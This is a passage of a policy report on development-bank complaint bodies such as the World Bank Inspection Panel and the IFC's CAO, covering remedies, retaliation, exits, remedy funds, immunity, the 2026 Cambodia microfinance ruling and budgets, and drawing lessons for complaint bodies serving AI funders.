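The timing helped them, because the company could meet their main demand by changing its plans before anyone had lost a house. Accountability Counsel's *Beyond remedies* argues that communities complain to prevent damage as much as to repair it. For an AI funder, the equivalent would be a complaint about a benefits system made before the agency switches it on, when the developer would only have to rewrite some of it and nobody has lost an income.

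In western Uganda, residents complained that construction workers upgrading a World Bank-financed road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal had sexually abused girls, some of whom became pregnant. The Bank cancelled its funding for the road in December 2015. The Bank's Inspection Panel reported the following year that the Bank had failed to foresee the risks of bringing a large workforce into a poor rural area and had supervised the project badly. Management's action plan included support for the girls, such as counselling, health care and help with schooling.

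The case had a more visible effect on the Bank than on the girls' lives. Gonzalo Castro de la Mata, then finishing his term as the Panel's chair, said in Devex's *World Bank Inspection Panel chair* that the Panel's greatest legacy was the policies it had changed. He pointed to the Ugandan case and a similar one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after which the Bank brought in experts on gender-based violence, wrote guidelines and set up a task force. Accountability Counsel's researchers did not ask about sexual violence in some cases, for fear of traumatising people again, so their study adds little on how survivors judge such programmes.

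The IFC bought shares in Bridge International Academies, which runs low-cost private schools, to help the company grow. In 2020 the CAO opened its own inquiry into sexual abuse at the company's Kenyan schools, and the IFC sold its stake in 2022, while the inquiry was still under way. The investigators found that the IFC had not properly considered the risk of child sexual abuse when it invested or afterwards.

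By then the IFC had no shares it could use to press the company. In March 2024 it published an action plan under which it would itself pay for a programme to support survivors. The plan centred on services such as counselling and health care, and campaigners objected that it offered no direct compensation. In March 2026, about six years after the CAO opened the case, management was still carrying out the plan and the CAO was monitoring it, according to the World Bank Group task force.

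Bridge matters as a precedent because a lender paid to repair harm after it had ended its investment in the company. That took an extreme case, with child victims and heavy press coverage, and communities with less shocking complaints cannot count on the same treatment.

### Who pays, and who can insist

Lenders' complaint bodies can't order anyone to pay, so repair depends on management, the board and the client. Accountability Counsel thinks it is time to discuss bodies whose recommendations would bind the lender.

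Lenders usually expect the client to pay, since the client ran the project and profited from it. This makes sense, because a company that knew its lender would pay for every mistake would have less reason to be careful. But the approach fails when the client can't or won't pay. In Liberia, a biomass company with a loan from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, the former US lender, left workers with injuries and unpaid wages, and its employees sexually abused local women. The company failed and sold its assets. A complaint led the lender to improve its policies, but the workers are still asking its successor for a remedy.

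A lender's leverage over a client also declines with time. Suppose it pays out a $100 million loan in five equal instalments. After the third, it can still withhold $40 million. After the fifth, it can only threaten to declare a default. Once the client has repaid the loan, which it may do early, the lender can do almost nothing except refuse to lend again. Many complaints come late because people often notice the harm only after construction.

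In Costa Rica, the CAO judged the IFC's response to its findings on the Reventazón hydropower project unsatisfactory, but stopped monitoring because the IFC no longer had an investment in the company and would not promise anything further. In Pakistan, the Asian Development Bank cancelled its loan for a sewage plant in Rawalpindi after people complained about how the authorities had taken their land. The cancellation took the bank out of the dispute but compensated no one. In the Brazilian city of São José dos Campos, the Inter-American Development Bank's investigators found that living conditions in one neighbourhood had deteriorated during the bank's nine years of involvement in resettling people. The bank told residents that it was no longer financing the project.

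Six of the 25 complaints covered by the interviews involved an early exit of this kind. Across the whole data set, lenders and clients cancelled 6% of their commitments and had not finished another 12% when monitoring ended.

A complaint body can take up a case even after the funder has left the project. In 2002, Pehuenche women in Chile complained to the CAO about the Pangue dam, which had helped prompt the CAO's creation. The IFC had already left the project, but the CAO accepted the complaint because of the IFC's earlier role and unfulfilled commitments. CAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes an agreement that funded local development and the preservation of the women's culture. Under its current rules, the CAO would accept such a late complaint only in exceptional circumstances.

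Compensation may not reach the people it is meant for. Complainants in six of 17 interviews about compliance cases said that compensation had been late, inadequate or denied, or had never come. After a Panel case on a power line in Nepal, a resident alleged that one villager had received 20,000 rupees while the records showed 2 million. Payments to "households" often went to the man at the head of the family, and nobody checked whether his wife received any of it. Anyone who pays compensation should ask a sample of recipients what they received and compare their answers with the accounts.

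### What complainants risk

In 21 of the 25 complaints, interviewees mentioned retaliation, violence or threats. The researchers chose cases partly by whom they could reach, so the figure is not an estimate for all complaints. It could be too high, since campaign groups tend to work on the most bitter disputes. But the researchers also left out several people for whom an interview might have been traumatic, which could make it too low.

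Some of the retaliation was violent. A community leader in Ecuador received death threats while the Inter-American Development Bank's complaint body was handling the case, and left the country within two days of being warned that the authorities would imprison or kill them. In Nepal, the police arrested dozens of people at a protest against the power line. Retaliation also took legal and economic forms. The company behind the Amulsar gold mine in Armenia brought more than 20 defamation suits against activists, journalists and members of parliament, and a Moroccan complainant described a blacklist that had kept troublemakers out of work for ten years.

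Fear reduces the remedy people get even when their complaint goes ahead. Frightened people accept poor settlements, stop attending meetings, or tell a visiting monitor that everything is fine. So when management reports that an action plan is complete, the people who know best may not dispute it.

Lenders can help stop the intimidation of complainants, sometimes with little effort. In the Bujagali dam case in Uganda, a strongly worded letter from the World Bank to its client immediately stopped the intimidation. This is only one case, though, and the client still needed the Bank. Accountability Counsel wants complaint bodies to assess the risk to complainants before and during each case, give them a private way to report threats, and call on the lender to suspend a project if threats continue.

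People who complain about AI may face milder retaliation, but some will depend on the organisation they are complaining about. A worker whose employer monitors staff with an AI system the funder supported can lose their job, and someone who has lost one benefit because of an automated register may fear losing another. A company could also close a complainant's account, cutting off their access to the record of what happened. An AI funder should make retaliation a breach of its contracts and say how it will respond, such as by withholding the next payment or ending a discount on computing.

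### Leaving responsibly

The IFC has responded to criticism of its exits with two documents. In 2024 it published an approach to responsible exit, under which it considers environmental and social problems before leaving an investment. In 2025 it and MIGA adopted an interim approach to remedial action for responding when a project they support has harmed people, which the IFC is still piloting. The World Bank Group task force expects these steps, together with the decisions on Bridge, to narrow but not end the disagreement between the CAO and the IFC over cases after exit. The two disagree about whether the IFC must act on its own to repair harm once it has little influence over a former client.

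An early test of the IFC's approach to exit is not encouraging. Communities near coal plants in the Philippines had complained about the IFC's investment in the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, which financed the plants. The IFC sold its last shares in the bank in 2025, after publishing the approach. The communities were still seeking a remedy in October 2026, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026).

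The status of the two documents is also a problem. A document that the IFC calls an approach may well not be a policy that the CAO can apply. If it isn't, the IFC could leave an investment irresponsibly without breaking a rule.

Accountability Counsel proposes a binding policy that would bar lenders from leaving a project during a complaint without an exit plan on which they have consulted the people affected. The policy would also require lenders' contracts to impose higher penalties on clients that repay early and leave harm unrepaired. The second proposal seems more useful because it covers exits that the lender doesn't control. A comparable clause for an AI investor could require the developer to keep answering the complaint body after the investor sells its shares. The investor would have to negotiate this when it buys the shares, because the developer has no reason to agree to it later.

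A development bank can also offer repair while denying fault, as a recent case in Cambodia shows. Eighteen people complained about pressure from microfinance lenders that the IFC had supported, and reported losing land and going without enough food. In June 2026 the IFC's board ruled that the IFC had broken no policy, but still approved a special action plan for the complainants, with a facilitator and monitoring by the CAO. Separating repair from blame in this way can get help to people sooner. But the plan covers only these complainants, although the investigation had found failures in the IFC's investments in six lenders. The board also barred new complaints of the same kind, so other borrowers with the same losses have no way to ask for the same help.

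### A fund for repair

A remedy fund deals with the problem of exit because the money is already there when the client leaves. Accountability Counsel recommends that banks set aside contingency money, centrally and in each client's project, so that nobody has to search for a budget after a finding. A small charge on each investment is one simple way to fill such a fund.

Suppose an AI funder makes 40 investments a year averaging $12.5 million each, or $500 million in total, and pays 0.5% of each into the fund, or $2.5 million a year. If one investment in 50 leads to harm that costs $2 million to repair, the funder should expect 0.8 such cases a year, at a cost of $1.6 million, and the fund would grow by about $0.9 million a year. The break-even rate is the chance of harm multiplied by the cost of repair and divided by the average size of an investment, which in this example is 0.02 × $2 million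 ÷ $12.5 million, or 0.32%.

The break-even rate is higher if the fund must also cover rare disasters. If each investment had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to harm costing $100 million, such as a security failure that exposes the private records of a large population, the rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points to 1.12%. The fund would then collect $5.6 million a year and, after paying for ordinary cases, hold $20 million at the end of five years. There is about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) that such a disaster would happen within those five years, and the fund could then pay no more than a fifth of the cost.

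Funders could reduce this risk by pooling their money. Ten funders of the same size would have $40 million a year left after ordinary cases. They would expect a disaster about once every two and a half years, by which time they would have saved the $100 million to pay for it. A disaster could still happen before they had saved enough, so they would need insurance or a promise from each member to top up the fund.

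The probabilities in this example are invented, and no record of harm from AI investments is long enough to estimate real ones. A funder could begin with a rate of about 1% and adjust it every few years as cases accumulate. Some harms, such as a pandemic caused with the help of an AI model, would cost more than any fund of this kind could cover.

The contract can let the fund pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer, which mostly answers the objection that a fund lets careless developers escape responsibility. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the fund bears the loss, as it should, because the victims had no say in the investment.

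The funder's managers should not control the payments. The complaint body could recommend a sum, and a trustee outside the company could pay it unless the board objects publicly within, say, 30 days. The CAO's investigations already go ahead by default in the same way.

The fund could also pay for relief while a case is still running. Herders in Mongolia who complained to the CAO about the Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine had interim agreements, and Accountability Counsel notes that such agreements can include compensation before the final settlement. A family whose well has run dry beside a data centre may need a tanker of water next week more than a larger payment in two years.

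### Immunity and the fishermen of Gujarat

People harmed by a development bank's project have usually had nowhere else to go. Governments give international organisations legal immunity, or protection from lawsuits, so that no member country can control them through its courts. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives them the same immunity as foreign governments, which was almost complete at the time. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 later allowed lawsuits against foreign governments over commercial activity, but the federal appeals court in Washington held that international organisations kept the older, wider protection.

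Fishing communities near the Tata Mundra power plant in Gujarat challenged that view. The IFC had lent $450 million for the plant, and the loan agreement allowed it to withdraw support if the company did not follow an environmental and social plan. When the IFC did little about the CAO's findings, Budha Ismail Jam and others sued the IFC in Washington.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled seven to one for the communities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the 1945 act gives international organisations the same immunity that foreign governments have today, so people can sue these organisations over commercial activity. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, partly because he feared that lawsuits would hinder the organisations' work. Roberts answered that an organisation's founding charter can grant it more immunity, that some development lending may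 not count as commercial, and that a lawsuit must have a strong enough connection to the United States.

The communities failed on the last condition. In 2020 the trial court dismissed their case, ruling that it was really about the running of a plant in India. The appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. The plant's owner has meanwhile repaid its loan. *Jam* ended the lenders' near-complete immunity in principle, but it has not given most people harmed by their projects a court that will hear them.

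This explains why people keep using complaint bodies that usually disappoint them. Most of the people Accountability Counsel interviewed said that the harm had not been fully repaired but that they would complain again. It also partly explains why, according to Accountability Counsel, the banks' lawyers avoid terms such as "remedy" that they think might create liability.

A private AI funder has no such immunity. A victim can sue a cloud company or an investment fund in an ordinary court, but to win, they must usually show that the funder owed them a duty and caused the harm. The complaint body is then an alternative to a court and needs to do what courts do badly. It can take a claim too small to interest a lawyer, look into harm that broke no law, and obtain an apology or a change in how the funder invests. It can also publish evidence from the funder's files that a victim might never get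 by suing.

The possibility of a lawsuit gives the funder a reason to settle that the IFC has mostly lacked. It also gives the funder's lawyers a reason to keep the complaint body's reports vague, because plaintiffs could cite any finding, as the communities in Gujarat did with the CAO's findings against the IFC. A funder can reduce this pressure by having the body rule only on whether staff followed the funder's own rules, and by stating that payments from the remedy fund are not an admission of legal fault. Its board should still commit in advance to publishing the findings.

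Two further rules would protect complainants. First, the funder should not require people to give up their right to sue in return for emergency help, which they may be too desperate to refuse. Requiring this may be fair for a full settlement if an independent lawyer has advised them. Second, the funder should agree to pause the deadline for suing while a complaint is open. Otherwise, someone who went to the complaint body first could run out of time to sue. In California, for example, people generally have two years to sue over a personal injury, and the official timeline for a CAO case can be nearly that long even without mediation.

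## Protecting the body's independence

Investigators can criticise their own institution freely only if it cannot easily punish them or cancel their findings. Every lender calls its complaint body independent, so a designer learns more by breaking independence into parts that an outsider can check: who appoints and removes the head, whom the head reports to, who sets the budget, who decides to investigate, who may publish, who interprets the rules, and where staff may work after they leave.

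The Inspection Panel and the CAO differ on most of these points. The Asian Development Bank's complaint body differs from both because it has two heads. A special project facilitator runs dispute resolution, and a chair leads the Compliance Review Panel, which investigates.

### Choosing the head

The Inspection Panel's three members serve staggered five-year terms and take turns as chair, so it has had fifteen chairs since 1993. The CAO has had three directors general since 1999. The World Bank Group task force prefers the CAO's arrangement because the board then deals with the same person for years, and it found no evidence that the CAO's reports were less independent than the Panel's. Some of the people it consulted worried that one person might come under too much pressure or become too hard to hold to account, whereas three members could support each other.

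A selection panel that includes directors and representatives of civil society and business chooses a candidate to head the CAO. The World Bank Group's president then nominates that person, and the boards confirm the choice. The nomination is a weak point because the president runs the management that the CAO investigates, but the outsiders on the panel make it harder for a president to nominate a friend.

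At the Asian Development Bank, the compliance chair serves a non-renewable five-year term. The facilitator serves three years and can be extended for two more, which gives a facilitator who wants the extension a reason to avoid conflict in the third year. The heads at the EBRD and the Inter-American Development Bank can also serve a second term, while the African Development Bank appoints its head once, for six years. The task force sees some value in keeping a proven head and suggests that a mixed panel, not management, could decide on renewal. A single long term seems safer, because six years is enough time to learn the job and no one has to decide who sits on a renewal panel.

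The Panel's founding resolution also let only the Bank's executive directors remove a member, and only for cause. An AI funder should copy that rule, but a board that dislikes a finding may have ways to respond other than dismissal, as the case of the CAO's head showed in 2026.

### Reporting lines, money and later jobs

The Panel and the CAO both report to their boards. The compliance chair at the Asian Development Bank does too, but the facilitator there reports to the bank's president. The task force warned that copying this arrangement at the World Bank would make mediation less independent of management, and the Asian bank is considering a change. Mediators need protection even though, unlike investigators, they don't accuse anyone. A settlement often requires the lender to do something it would rather not do, and a mediator who reports to the president may not press for it.

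The two heads of a complaint body can also come into conflict. The Inter-American Development Bank tried this design from 2010 to 2012, and its board had to mediate between the two sides before putting one person in charge. The World Bank also had friction between the Panel and the newer Dispute Resolution Service, though much less after the board abolished a shared secretary's post in 2025. The Asian bank's two heads seem to get along, perhaps partly because they don't compete for the same money. The board leads the budget process for compliance, while the facilitator's budget goes through a different process.

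The boards of the World Bank Group decide the budgets of the Panel and the CAO, which keeps managers from cutting off an investigator's funds but doesn't protect the investigator from the board. Directors review the CAO's work plan, staffing and budget together every year, and an unhappy board could approve a little less each time without giving a reason. A new body could guard against this with a minimum budget, set for several years, that the board may raise but not lower.

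Rules on later employment matter because an investigator who wants a job in the lending department next year may go easy on it now. The 1993 resolution barred Panel members from working for the World Bank Group after their term. According to the task force, the CAO's conflict-of-interest rules cover staff as well as leaders, while the Panel's cover only leaders. The wider rule is better because staff do much of the reading and interviewing behind a finding.

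Staff at a body that oversees AI funders could be tempted by future jobs at the developers they investigate as well as at the funder, because those developers want people who can test models. A lifetime ban on working in the industry would leave the body with nobody to hire, so the most it could ask of ordinary staff is probably a ban of about two years on joining the funder or any developer whose case they handled. The head should accept a permanent ban on working for the funder.

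| | Inspection Panel | CAO | Asian Development Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Three members, rotating chair | One director general | Facilitator and compliance chair |
| Term | Five years, staggered | Five years | Facilitator three years, up to two more; chair five years, once |
| Reports to | Board | Boards | Facilitator to the president, chair to the board |
| Budget | Board | Boards | Board-led for compliance, separate process for the facilitator |
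| Decision to investigate | Goes ahead unless a director objects | Director general | Board |

Publication and the interpretation of the rules are harder to put in a table, because the outcome of a dispute depends less on the written procedure than on what the board is prepared to do. The Panel's members put their names on their reports, but the board receives each report before the public does. The board can also tell the Panel how to interpret the Panel's mandate, and the task force notes that it has done so. At the Asian Development Bank, the board votes on each investigation, which lets it settle arguments about the mandate before the work begins. The CAO's board has fewer chances to intervene early, but in June 2026 it intervened at the end.

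### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks tend to ignore. The IFC had made 13 investments in six such lenders in Cambodia: ACLEDA, Amret, Prasac, Hattha Bank, LOLC and Sathapana. In 2022 two Cambodian groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the CAO on behalf of 18 borrowers. They alleged that the lenders' practices were predatory and that the IFC had not properly vetted the lenders before investing, as LICADHO's *IFC Board to Review CAO’s Decision to Investigate Cambodian MFI Complaint* explains.

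The CAO spent seven months reviewing the complaint and decided on 13 June 2023 that it deserved an investigation. IFC management asked the board to review that decision. The board then extended its deadline to 28 July, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cambodia* (2023). While the directors deliberated, the CAO could not publish the appraisal explaining its decision. The investigation went ahead after the review.

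The CAO's investigation report has the date 10 October 2025 in its file name, and management's reply has 5 February 2026. The public saw neither until 24 June 2026, after the board had read both and decided.

The 142-page report describes extensive harm directly related to several areas in which the IFC broke its rules, including its obligations under its own Sustainability Policy, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026). Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) says the harm included lost land and livelihoods, hunger, a higher risk of suicide and threats of retaliation.

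On 23 June the IFC's board approved management's report, and the next day the IFC published its conclusion that "there has been no policy noncompliance" under the Sustainability Policy. The board also approved a "Special Management Action Plan", described in IFC (2026). The IFC will hire a local facilitator to help the 18 complainants, for instance by getting their loans restructured, repayments deferred or interest adjusted. It will help them use Cambodia's existing channels, such as a consumer protection centre, the central bank's hotline and a national mediation service. It also promised to support a new financial ombudsman in the country and better certification in responsible lending for about 65,000 credit officers.

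Some of this is more than complainants usually get. A restructured loan helps a family that is skipping meals to make its repayments, and a working ombudsman could help far more people than the CAO ever will. The referral to national channels is weaker, because those channels already existed when the borrowers took their complaint to Washington. Presumably they would not have done so if a hotline had solved the problem.

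Janine Ferretti, the CAO's director general, resigned the day after the board's statement. Her only explanation in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (Ferretti, 2026) is that her decision to step down on 1 August came "in the wake of the Board's decision". The announcement contains no criticism of the directors.

The board went further in July with seven decisions, which the CAO published on the 6th (CAO, 2026). The most important directed the CAO to suspend its open cases about the treatment of microfinance borrowers and to accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. The notice lists nine related cases from Cambodia and one from Rwanda, while *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (Dooley, 2026) reports ten from Cambodia. The board also told the CAO to ask 11 other Cambodian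 complainants whether they would accept the same help as the first 18 "without pursuing an investigation".

The offer may be a good one, but the CAO's staff had to take it to people whose complaints the board had just frozen. Those people then had to choose between accepting the help and waiting for a process that might never restart. An independent body should be able to tell complainants what it thinks of such an offer, and the investigation should stay open while they decide.

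### The argument over what the rules covered

Dooley reports that the board sided with management. The dispute was over whether the Sustainability Framework, the IFC's set of environmental and social rules, covers how a lender treats its borrowers. The board decided that the framework does not cover the risks people face from lending and debt collection, according to FinDev Gateway's *Joint Statement Responds to IFC Board Decisions on Cambodia Microfinance*. If so, the IFC's staff could not have broken the framework by failing to check those risks, however badly the borrowers fared.

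Management made this argument as part of a broader case for microfinance. Its report to the board, IFC (2026), covers the World Bank Group's commitment to financial inclusion and the growth of microfinance in Cambodia before the investigation. In its statement, the board credited the IFC's Cambodian clients with reaching more than 400,000 very small businesses and 1.7 million farmers, and noted that 1.3 billion adults worldwide have no bank account.

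The narrow reading has some merit. The IFC wrote its standards mostly with mines, factories and power plants in mind. A family that sells a field to repay a loan has not lost it to a construction project. If every harsh loan counted as a social impact, the CAO could become the consumer ombudsman for millions of borrowers on several continents. National regulators are better placed to do that job, at least in countries where they actually protect borrowers.

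Critics reply that the harm in the report was the kind the framework exists to prevent. Poor people lost land, income and food because of a business that the IFC financed. The Bank Information Center called the board's move unprecedented and "a coup against the CAO", and objected that it freed management from the duty to draw up an action plan to address the harm. The board did approve a plan, but as a favour to 18 people, whereas a finding of breach would have required management to draw one up. More than 60 non-profit groups and experts signed a joint statement against the decision, which appears in Both ENDS's *Statement on CAO Cambodia Microfinance* and Inclusive Development International's *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending*. The signatories asked the directors to meet them, to publish how each had voted, and to make the IFC accept the findings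 and consult the complainants on a proper plan. They also argued that nobody can rely on the CAO if the board may reject its findings case by case.

The strongest evidence for the critics is in the board's seventh decision, which says the directors will consider "whether any part" of borrower protection belongs in the framework when they next update it. The directors chose management's reading of the existing rule over the one the CAO had reached after a long investigation, and gave no reasons in their public statement. The decision can still be read innocently, as a plan to extend a rule that has a gap.

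### Who has the last word on a rule

The boards have no say in what the investigators write, but the Cambodian case shows that this protection does little on its own, because whoever interprets the rules can undo any finding made under them. Nobody edited the CAO's report, disputed its account of hungry families or dismissed its head. The board nullified the finding of breach simply by deciding what a policy meant.

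A funder's board must keep some control over its own rules, because investigators sometimes misread a policy and the directors who approved it may know what they intended. Legislatures face the same difficulty when a court reads a statute in a way they dislike, and they usually amend the statute for the future and leave the judgment alone. The IFC's board could have accepted the finding for these 18 people, then openly rewritten the framework to exclude borrower protection and taken the criticism.

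The timing made things worse. Anyone could have asked in 2022, before the CAO had interviewed any borrowers, whether the rules covered debt collection. The case came before the board in the summer of 2023. The board's review at that stage was supposed to cover only technical criteria, but the procedure could have required management to raise any objection about scope then or lose the right to raise it. Instead, the borrowers waited about four years to learn that, in the board's view, the rules did not cover debt collection.

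Suppose a cloud company that funds AI has a rule that its staff must check whether a customer protects "vulnerable users". A customer's chatbot harms a teenager, and the complaint body finds that nobody at the company checked. The board then announces that "vulnerable users" always meant people with disabilities who need an accessible website. Nothing in the lenders' practice would stop the board from reinterpreting the rule this way after a complaint.

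Three changes to the lenders' procedure would help. Management should have to object to the scope of a complaint within a few weeks of the body admitting it, and the board should settle the objection before the investigation starts and publish its reasons. After that, the body's reading of the rules should stand for that case, and any change to a rule should apply only to later complaints. If management still thinks the investigators have got a rule badly wrong, an outsider such as a retired judge could give an opinion, which the funder would publish next to the finding.

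The board would still decide what to do about a finding. It could accept the finding and refuse to pay, and sometimes it would. But it is more awkward for directors to announce that their staff broke a rule and that they will do nothing about it than to announce that there was no breach. A complaint body without binding powers gets most of its pressure from that awkwardness.

Publication should follow a fixed schedule for the same reason. The CAO's report and the board's rejection of it became public on the same day because the board had ordered that the investigation report and management's reply appear together. It is fair for management to reply in the same volume, but not for the board to choose the date. If the funder had to publish the report within, say, 60 days of receiving it, the complainants and the press would have a chance to read it before the directors vote.

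### Three bodies become one

On 8 June 2026, two weeks before the Cambodian ruling, the World Bank Group's boards approved a plan to replace the CAO by merging the Group's three complaint bodies under one director general with the rank of vice president. The Bank announced the merger the next day (World Bank, 2026). It had considered a single body for public and private projects when it set up the Panel, and again in the late 1990s before it created the CAO.

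The two members of the task force, David Fairman and Charles Di Leva, found that all three bodies were working effectively overall and wrote that no crisis required a merger. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* quotes the group's policy director, Stephanie Amoako, who concluded that "integration isn't strictly needed."

The case for merging comes mostly from changes elsewhere in the World Bank Group. Its president, Ajay Banga, has been combining the staff of its public and private arms, including the environmental and social specialists. One team may now have to answer to different complaint bodies, with different rules, depending on which arm lent the money. Projects financed by both arms, such as the dam in Bhutan, raise the same difficulty, and without a merger the board would have to pick a complaint body each time. No other large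 development bank runs separate bodies for public and private projects. A merger would also give villagers who can't tell the IFC from the World Bank a single place to complain. The task force received unanimous support for a single web portal, although that doesn't require a merger.

But the task force also listed reasons for keeping some separation. The World Bank and the IFC still have separate environmental and social policies, so investigators will have to apply both. Governments borrow for decades and sit on the board as shareholders, while companies often come to the IFC late in a project, may leave early and have no vote. Investments through financial intermediaries need their own specialists. The argument for a full merger also becomes weaker if jointly financed projects remain a small share of the total.

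Bradlow and Hunter, writing for IPS in May before the vote, saw a chance to improve the bodies. Campaigners were mostly suspicious, and some told the task force they wondered whether the real aims were to save money and control the investigators. *CSO Statement on Merger* (2026), from the German environmental group Urgewald, protested that a webinar open to complainants was not enough consultation for a decision of this size, and that people harmed by Bank projects had never been at the centre of it. By September, two Accountability Counsel staff members were arguing in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) that the Bank was mistaking cuts in accountability for efficiency.

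The task force set out three options: keep the bodies apart with a common portal, merge them under two equal heads, or merge them under one. It thought the last had significant advantages, and the boards chose a single head. Three of the four other banks the task force examined already work this way. The main worry is that investigators will no longer report directly to the board. Bradlow told Bretton Woods Project that a compliance unit is truly independent only if the board appoints it, it reports only to the board, and management has no say in its operations. The Panel's members meet these conditions better than an investigations manager who works for a director general.

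The Cambodian case gives mixed support for the Panel's three-member structure. Ferretti's resignation removed the CAO's only head, whereas the Panel would still have had two members if one had resigned. But a report signed by three members would not have stopped the board from declaring that the rule meant something else, so campaigners who defend the Panel's structure may be defending the less important part of its independence.

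The new body's independence depends heavily on who writes its policy. The task force suggested that the new director general and management jointly lead a working group to draft it, as happened with the CAO's policy in 2021. Management knows how lending works, and its advice is useful. But if it helps lead the drafting, the people under investigation could define "harm" and "compliance" in ways that settle the next case like the Cambodian one in advance. Management should instead comment on the draft in public, like everybody else.

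The boards promised non-regression and said the merger would not affect open cases. Four weeks later, they suspended about ten of those cases. The suspension was not formally part of the merger, so it did not technically break the promise, but it changed the baseline for measuring regression. A policy excluding complaints from microfinance borrowers would have been a step back from the CAO's practice in May 2026 but would have matched it by July.

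### The search for a new head

CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026) opened the search for a director general on 3 August, and applications closed a month later. The terms are better than the old ones in two respects. The boards appoint the director general themselves, with their Committee on Development Effectiveness overseeing the process. The director general serves a single five-year term and may never work for the World Bank Group afterwards.

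The notice does not identify the selection committee. The CAO's policy required civil society representatives on it, and the task force recommended that they take part again. In Accountability Counsel's *45 civil society organizations call on the World Bank Group* (2026), the groups asked for a formal role on the committee, and by July Bretton Woods Project counted more than 50 organisations supporting the request. Including outsiders is a safeguard that is easy to add, because they can tell the public about a bad choice even though they can't force a good one.

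Meanwhile, people with other jobs are running the old bodies. The boards named Ibrahim Pam, who chairs the Inspection Panel, as acting head of the CAO from 2 August (CAO, 2026). Sabine Bernabè, who runs the World Bank Group's evaluation office, took over the Dispute Resolution Service on 20 July, after its head's term ended (World Bank, 2026). Both already work at some distance from the lending departments, so they are sensible temporary choices. But a caretaker with another office to run is in a poor position to fight the board over ten suspended cases.

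The World Bank Group may have since filled the post. In early November it chose Um Woo-jong, a former managing director general of the Asian Development Bank, as a vice president (박, 2026, *세계은행 부총재에 엄우종 전 ADB사무총장…두 번째 한국인 선임*). The new accountability head will hold that rank, but it is unconfirmed whether Um will take that job. If so, the boards have picked someone who knows development lending from the management side, and campaigners will want to know how the committee weighed that.

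### What thirty open cases would cost

An independent body also needs enough money to do its work, and the lenders' budgets give a rough idea of how much. The first four columns of figures below come from the task force, which collected budgets for the 2026 financial year. The case numbers for the four regional banks are from the end of 2025. The last two columns were calculated by division and multiplication.

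| Body | Budget, $ million | Open cases | Of which in monitoring | Staff | Budget per open case | Cost of 30 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAO | 15.15 | 46 | 18 | 43 | $329,000 | $9.9 million |
| Inspection Panel | 5.36 | 10 | – | 10, plus 2 shared | $536,000 | $16.1 million |
| Dispute Resolution Service | 4.83 | 4 | 2 | 9, plus 2 shared | $1.2 million | $36.2 million |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 4.4 | 22 | 17 | 14 | $200,000 | $6.0 million |
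| Asian Development Bank | 3.9 | 24 | – | 9 | $163,000 | $4.9 million |
| EBRD | 3.3 | 31 | 9 | 15 | $106,000 | $3.2 million |
| African Development Bank | 0.9 | 24 | 12 | 10 | $38,000 | $1.1 million |

Even without the Dispute Resolution Service, whose four cases are too few to mean much, the estimates for 30 cases run from $1.1 million to $16.1 million. The task force warned against treating this kind of division as a full comparison of costs. Some bodies pay for advisory work out of the same budget, and some handle simpler cases or settle them faster. The World Bank Group's bodies work worldwide and probably spend more on travel and interpreters than a regional bank's body does.

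The figures support this warning. Without the cases it is only monitoring, the CAO has 28, at $541,000 each, which is almost exactly the Panel's cost. So the CAO may look cheaper only because it counts cases that need little work. The EBRD objects to this adjustment because, it says, its monitoring takes nearly as much effort as the other stages. The African Development Bank's budget comes to $90,000 per staff member, which also has to cover travel, and some of its costs probably appear elsewhere in the bank's accounts. An AI funder that budgeted $1.1 million based on that row would probably run out of money before the end of the year.

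Staffing is a better basis for an estimate. The complaint bodies at the EBRD and the Inter-American Development Bank have roughly 0.5 and 0.6 staff for each open case, and the CAO has 0.9. If a body for AI funders needed 0.7, it would need 21 people for 30 cases. The Inter-American bank's body and the CAO have total budgets of about $314,000 and $352,000 per member of staff. At $330,000 each, 21 people would cost $6.9 million a year. Unlike the lenders' bodies, a body for AI funders would also have to re-run old versions of a model a thousand times, store confidential logs securely and hire people who can read them. Adding about $1.5 million for this technical work seems prudent, which brings the total to $8.4 million a year.

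The estimate could easily be wrong by several million dollars. With the EBRD's staff of 15 and its cost of $220,000 per person, plus the same technical budget, the total would be $4.8 million. With the CAO's ratios it would be $11.4 million. A designer should probably start near the middle of that range and review the figure after two years. By then it will be clear whether a typical AI case is more like a dispute over wells, which needs a mediator and a hydrologist, or a dispute over a chatbot, which needs several engineers.

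For a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, $8.4 million is negligible. The funder in the earlier remedy fund example invests $500 million a year, so the same budget would be 1.7% of everything it invests, more than the remedy fund would cost. That funder would also have far fewer than 30 open cases, since it expected less than one harmful investment a year, but it could not shrink the office in proportion. Even a body with three cases needs a head, a mediator, an investigator and someone to answer the phone, and the Dispute Resolution Service is an example of what a small office can cost. This minimum cost is the main practical reason for smaller funders to share a complaint body.

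## Public funders of AI

Governments and development banks are the AI funders most likely to have a complaint body already, and people have begun to test what those bodies can do about software. In 2024 the World Bank's Inspection Panel received two complaints about government data systems that the Bank had supported, one in Serbia and one in Ecuador, and investigated neither.

### A benefits register in Serbia

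Serbia's Social Card register pools data from benefit records and other government databases so that welfare offices can check who qualifies for support. On 31 March 2024 the A 11 Initiative, a Belgrade group that works on economic and social rights, complained to the Panel on behalf of six people, some of them Roma (case 24/03).

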